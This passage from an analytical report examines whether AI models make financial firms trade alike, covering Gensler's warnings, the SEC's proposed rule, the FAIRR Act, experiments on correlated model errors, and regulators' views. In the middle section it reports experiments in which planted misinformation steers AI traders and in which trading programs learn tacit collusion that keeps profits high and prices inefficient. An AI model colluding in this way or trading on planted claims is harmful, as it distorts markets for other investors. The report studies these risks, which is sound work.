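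The AI-washing cases have little to do with herding. A fund that falsely claims to use AI cannot be following the same AI signal as its rivals, and funds that all rely on one model can herd without deceiving anyone. But the cases do give a reason to be cautious about firms' own claims when estimating how widely AI is used.

### Congress and the FAIRR Act

Gensler testified to the House Financial Services Committee in April 2023, before the SEC proposed the rule, and to the Senate Banking Committee that September, while the rule was still open for public comment. In December 2023, two members of the Senate committee, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican John Kennedy, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, or FAIRR Act (S. 3554). The bill would have directed the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to coordinate regulators' response to threats AI poses to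 financial stability and look for gaps in their existing rules. It would also have let the regulators of credit unions and government-backed mortgage companies oversee firms that supply those institutions with AI.

The bill also addressed liability. Much of securities fraud law requires proof of intent or at least negligence, which is hard to establish when a model does something nobody foresaw. Under the bill, according to a note to the SEC's text of the Yale speech, anyone who deployed an AI model would have been responsible for everything it did, and for any resulting outcome, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Gensler called this "essentially" strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, although the exception for reasonable steps makes it milder.

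The bill's instructions to FSOC addressed the herding problem more directly than anything in the SEC's proposal. The liability section was less suited to it, because a firm could take every reasonable step with its own model and still sell at the same time as everyone else. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Why the rule and the cases did not address herding

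In his Yale speech, Gensler discussed herding and reliance on a few base models as "macro," or system-wide, risks. He put AI washing and the proposed rule under "micro," together with deception and faulty advice. Some critics still linked the rule to his larger fears. In ICI (2024), the head of the fund industry's trade association introduced the rule by saying that Gensler had major concerns about how AI would affect the broader economy.

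The earlier example of 100 firms shows how little the rule would have done about those concerns. Suppose they all license one model that ignores the firms' revenue. Each firm tests the model, finds no conflict of interest and records the result. It also truthfully tells its customers which model it uses. All 100 firms have complied with both the proposed rule and the law on AI washing, but they will still sell at the same time when the model gives a false alarm.

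The limit came partly from the statute. The SEC based the proposal on powers Congress gave it in 2010 to restrict sales practices, conflicts of interest and compensation schemes at brokers and advisers. Those powers concern how a firm treats its customers, and a firm does not mistreat customers merely by resembling its competitors.

Gensler had already said in 2023 that regulators mostly supervise institutions one at a time, while this danger comes from what the institutions share. In his Yale speech, he called for "new thinking on system-wide or macro-prudential policy interventions" and said that both regulators and firms would have to examine how much the financial system depended on particular models and data aggregators. He did not propose a specific intervention in the speech.

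The rule might even have made firms more alike. Gensler and Bailey had warned that rules on explainability could have this effect. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might be unable to keep using a model it could not explain, and its proposal would have held firms responsible for licensed models even when they could not see how those models worked. Markets Media's *SEC Urged to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* reports a related prediction from the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, that the rule would increase consolidation in the industry. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have had either effect.

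The record-keeping requirement could, however, have helped regulators see the overlap. SEC examiners could have asked many firms for their lists of covered technologies and compared them, which is close to what Gensler and Bailey had recommended for mapping dependencies. But the firms would have kept the lists in their own files, and the rule did not expressly require them to name each model's supplier.

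## Does AI make financial firms act alike? Objections and evidence

Regulators have little data on which financial firms use which AI models, so the dispute over Gensler's warning rests largely on what practitioners know about building models and on experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The experiments suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. They offer less evidence on whether real firms would trade on those mistakes at the same time, or whether doing so would cause a crisis.

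### Will firms really share models?

Angelo Calvello, a columnist and investment manager, thinks AI won't make financial firms act alike. In *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, published in Institutional Investor, he calls the link that Gensler and Bailey draw between deep learning and instability a "false causal nexus." A manager who builds a deep learning model has to choose the data and how to clean it, the type and size of the network, how fast it learns and how often to retrain it. Calvello argues that two managers using the same kind of network on the same problem would still end up with different models.

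Calvello thinks the older quantitative methods are the real monoculture. He says most traditional managers feed the same price and economic data into a few decades-old techniques, chiefly versions of linear regression, and he blames this for the quant quake of 2007. Calvello has a commercial interest because he co-founded Rosetta Analytics, which invests with deep reinforcement learning. But he is right that AI should be compared with the methods it replaces, which were never very varied. If 100 funds that used the same regression model each switched to their own neural network, herding could decrease.

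However, models built differently can still behave alike if they learn from the same data, as Gensler and Bailey pointed out. Calvello's argument also applies mainly to firms that build their own models, because a small bank that licenses a credit model from a supplier makes few of these choices.

Calvello points out that many investment managers already share data and software suppliers. Many get their data from Bloomberg, FactSet or Refinitiv, and more than 1,000 pension funds, asset managers, banks and companies use BlackRock's Aladdin platform for some or all of their investment process. He mentions this to show that the risk is not new, but it also shows how many firms can depend on one supplier. Aladdin's customers can still use it to reach different decisions, so the number of users measures dependence rather than herding.

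Similar figures for AI models would help settle the question. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) complained of a "scarcity of consistent, representative data on AI usage," as quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024). It added that authorities know even less about lightly regulated firms, which Gensler and Bailey expected to adopt deep learning fastest. Gensler's expectation that one or two language models will dominate each of the largest economies is therefore still a forecast.

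Gensler estimated in an interview with EconoFact that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance is of an older kind. This helps Calvello's case somewhat, because the older kind includes the deep learning he defends. The economist Jon Danielsson similarly notes in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that generative AI gets most of the attention, although other types can matter more in finance. Gensler's figure is rough, and it describes how firms use AI, not how much money they manage with it. If it is about right, most of the recent experiments address the smaller part of the problem, because they test language models.

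### Do AI systems trade alike?

Two Federal Reserve economists have produced some of the best evidence for Gensler's opponents. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a herding test that Cipriani and Guarino had earlier used on 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset that will prove to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. A participant herds by ignoring the hint and copying the majority. The models followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the test, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals.

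The reason for this independence is less reassuring. In a revised version, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round in which most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7, one of the four models, valued the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. It used only the hint, leaving the crowd's opinion out of the calculation rather than weighing and rejecting it. A trader who also drew the right conclusion from the earlier purchases would have valued the asset at 96 or 83, and would have bought either way.

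Hansen and Lee also told the models when herding would be profitable. With that information, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions in the version of the test where herding could be profitable. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the currency of the experiment. A firm that tunes a model for profit has an incentive to give it the same information.

The experiment also does not test Gensler's main mechanism. Each participant's hint was drawn separately, so Hansen and Lee could test copying but not the effect of a shared signal. They say monoculture was not their focus. If all the hints came from one faulty source, a model that followed its hint would add to the herding. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the work at a Dallas Fed conference, asked in *AI and Financial Stability* what would count as private information for an AI model in a real market, since almost everything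 it can use is public.

One of Hansen and Lee's side experiments is closer to what Gensler fears. They changed the hints' colors so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, which accounted for the 25 percent error rate across the four models. About a quarter of decisions would have been wrong in a market divided equally among the four models, compared with all of them if everyone had used Claude 3.5.

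Ross, So and colleagues (2026) test monoculture more directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared the remainders. These were correlated, more strongly among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

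The effect on a market depends on two quantities: the variance σ² of one model's remainder, and the average correlation ρ between models. For N models, the variance of the average remainder is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

The second term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the first does not. Ross and colleagues measured the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the first term, which they call the floor, at 0.010. If 100 firms each used a different model, and the models were as similar as these, the variance of the average would be about 0.0101. With independent models it would be about 0.0002, nearly fifty times less. These measurements suggest that the earlier example of 100 firms was too optimistic in assuming that separate models make unrelated errors. The evidence that capability drives the similarity is weaker, because the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models.

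Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market in which the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model. When they had an accurate estimate of the value, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. In another set of runs, every AI trader received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average pricing error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction.

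This supports Gensler's claim that common information can make a whole market wrong, but also shows that a monoculture with good information can improve prices. Because the false comments told the traders to act on the lower estimate, the test shows how easily planted misinformation can move many copies of a model. It is weaker evidence of how often such models would go wrong without it.

Research outside finance suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors,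 even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared makers or designs. This is a problem for Calvello's argument, because different designs did not prevent models from making the same mistakes. However, the models he has in mind train on narrower data and may differ more.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which resembles the lending example Gensler gave his students in 2020. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of this agreement is desirable, because a weak applicant should do badly with every employer, just as a borrower who cannot repay should with every lender. But it also means that an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other chances of an interview.

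Forecasting is closer to investing than multiple-choice tests are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The models had probably seen the answers to some of the questions in training. The measure also exaggerates the similarity, because two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither knew anything. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree more than expected simply because some questions are hard for all of them, so any measure of monoculture depends on the comparison chosen.

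Not all trading experiments find that AI models act alike, either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide range of behavior across language models in simulated asset markets. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models varied less than people but did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders create. A market with more AI could therefore have fewer ordinary bubbles but still be more exposed to a mistake the models share.

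Trading programs can also learn to coordinate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs were given an asset's true value and learned by trial and error how to trade on it. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their profits above the competitive level and left prices further from the true value than competition would have.

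The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect value, they held back until the price moved too far from its usual level, and then all traded aggressively for a while. These episodes cost every program money, so the threat of one discouraged each program from trading aggressively on its own. In noisier markets, a program that traded aggressively and had bad luck would drop the strategy and never learn that it was profitable on average. The researchers call this second route "artificial stupidity."

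Aaron Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That matters for antitrust law but not much for financial stability, because the effect on prices is the same whatever it is called. The study's result supports the pathway that Gensler and Bailey called algorithmic coordination. Dou and colleagues gave every program the same algorithm and settings, though Goldstein says in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. Still, the colluding programs held back from trading, which is different from rushing to sell. Such collusion would leave a market with less liquidity, so a large sale from some other cause would move prices further.

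### Would acting alike be enough to cause a crisis?

These experiments mostly examine effects on prices, and none tests the last step in Gensler's argument, from falling prices to a wider crisis. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, for example, a market maker always quotes a price within a fixed spread, and there are no lenders to force anyone to sell.

Danielsson and his co-author Andreas Uthemann argue that AI would make the step more dangerous. According to Hansen and Lee, Danielsson and Uthemann expect more intense crises because AI can respond to shocks quickly, and they warn that its spread may lead firms to use similar models. Speed matters because officials and potential buyers need time to act. If Long-Term Capital Management's trading partners had used software that closed out their positions within minutes, the 1998 rescue would have come too late.

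*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, recommends that authorities acquire AI systems that can communicate directly with those of financial firms. It also recommends emergency lending that starts automatically. Such loans would arrive in time, but firms that could count on them might take more risk beforehand. Speed can also help, since a fast model with good information can buy when prices fall too far.

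Even a small share of AI traders might destabilize a market. At a conference in May 2026, the venture capitalist and MIT research fellow Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which AI traders watched the whole market and adapted to one another. Once they made up about 6 percent of the market, it began to move in step and had a series of crises, according to the transcript in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). If he is right, the modest share of language models in Gensler's estimate offers little reassurance. Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental," though, and the threshold in such a simulation can depend heavily on its assumptions.

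He also gave language models thinly disguised versions of seven past financial shocks. The models overreacted to minor events and underreacted to serious ones. Models that underreact might not start a panic, but they could let the same bad investments build up at many firms.

At the same conference, the economist Thierry Foucault described a different problem for the authorities. He and his colleagues had let algorithms set prices for an asset, and the algorithms tended to stop learning before they reached the most competitive price. The researchers could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very hard to predict. A regulator who wanted to change market rules to prevent herding might have the same difficulty.

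### What official bodies have concluded

The FSB's most recent warning came in an August 2026 letter to the G20, in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits many firms or "shared technology dependencies" at once. Such disruption resembles the outage Gensler described in his May interview more than it resembles herding.

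In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for the boards and managers of financial institutions to adopt AI responsibly. The practices apply to one institution at a time, which Gensler considers insufficient. The FSB does recognize the danger of monoculture. According to Hansen and Lee, it raised the possibility in its 2024 report that widespread AI use would make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated.

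Of these bodies, the Bank of England has come closest to Gensler's view. In April 2025, its *Financial Stability in Focus* noted that firms' collective behavior can threaten the financial system even when supervisors manage the risks at each firm well. In March 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that the risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). The committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

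The Bank has also begun to test the idea. In April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told members of Parliament that the Bank was running simulations and that its tests would cover herding that could amplify selloffs, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026). She was answering a committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In July, the Bank's stability report listed cyberattacks, the debts of AI companies and a possible bubble in AI shares among the threats, according to *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026). Two of these overlap with Gensler's bubble warning.

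The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has become more optimistic about AI since Gensler left. At the council's July 2026 meeting, staff presented the AI working group's efforts and reported on four roundtables with the private sector, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). In testimony on the council's 2025 annual report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council was promoting the responsible use of AI "to strengthen financial stability." He also warned that poorly understood or unchecked use could worsen shocks, as New Kerala's *AI Emerges as New Financial Stability Test for US, Says Treasury's Bessent* reports. Unlike earlier reports, the 2025 report doesn't describe nearly every major market as a vulnerability, so the new format may explain part of the change in tone.

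FSOC first flagged AI as a risk in its 2023 annual report. The examples quoted in CTech's *Unsupervised AI acceleration sparks regulator concerns for U.S. financial health* are cyber and model risks, which an examiner can look for at a single firm. Gensler had pressed the issue at both FSOC and the FSB, so their early warnings are not fully independent support for his view.

Hansen and Lee cite the International Monetary Fund's 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* for the finding that herding is among the most commonly cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. This is evidence of widespread concern, not of herding itself. The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote another 2024 report, *AI in the Real World*. According to Wharton, it described hedge funds' growing reliance on AI in trading and warned that opaque models make it hard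 for funds to explain their decisions to clients. Calvello thought the report contained misunderstandings similar to Gensler's.

Goldstein agrees with officials that similar algorithms can cause herding, but he thinks they pay too little attention to how trading programs affect one another. In his work with Dou and Ji, programs can also become more alike by learning in the same market. If that happens in practice, more AI suppliers would not be enough to keep firms' models different.
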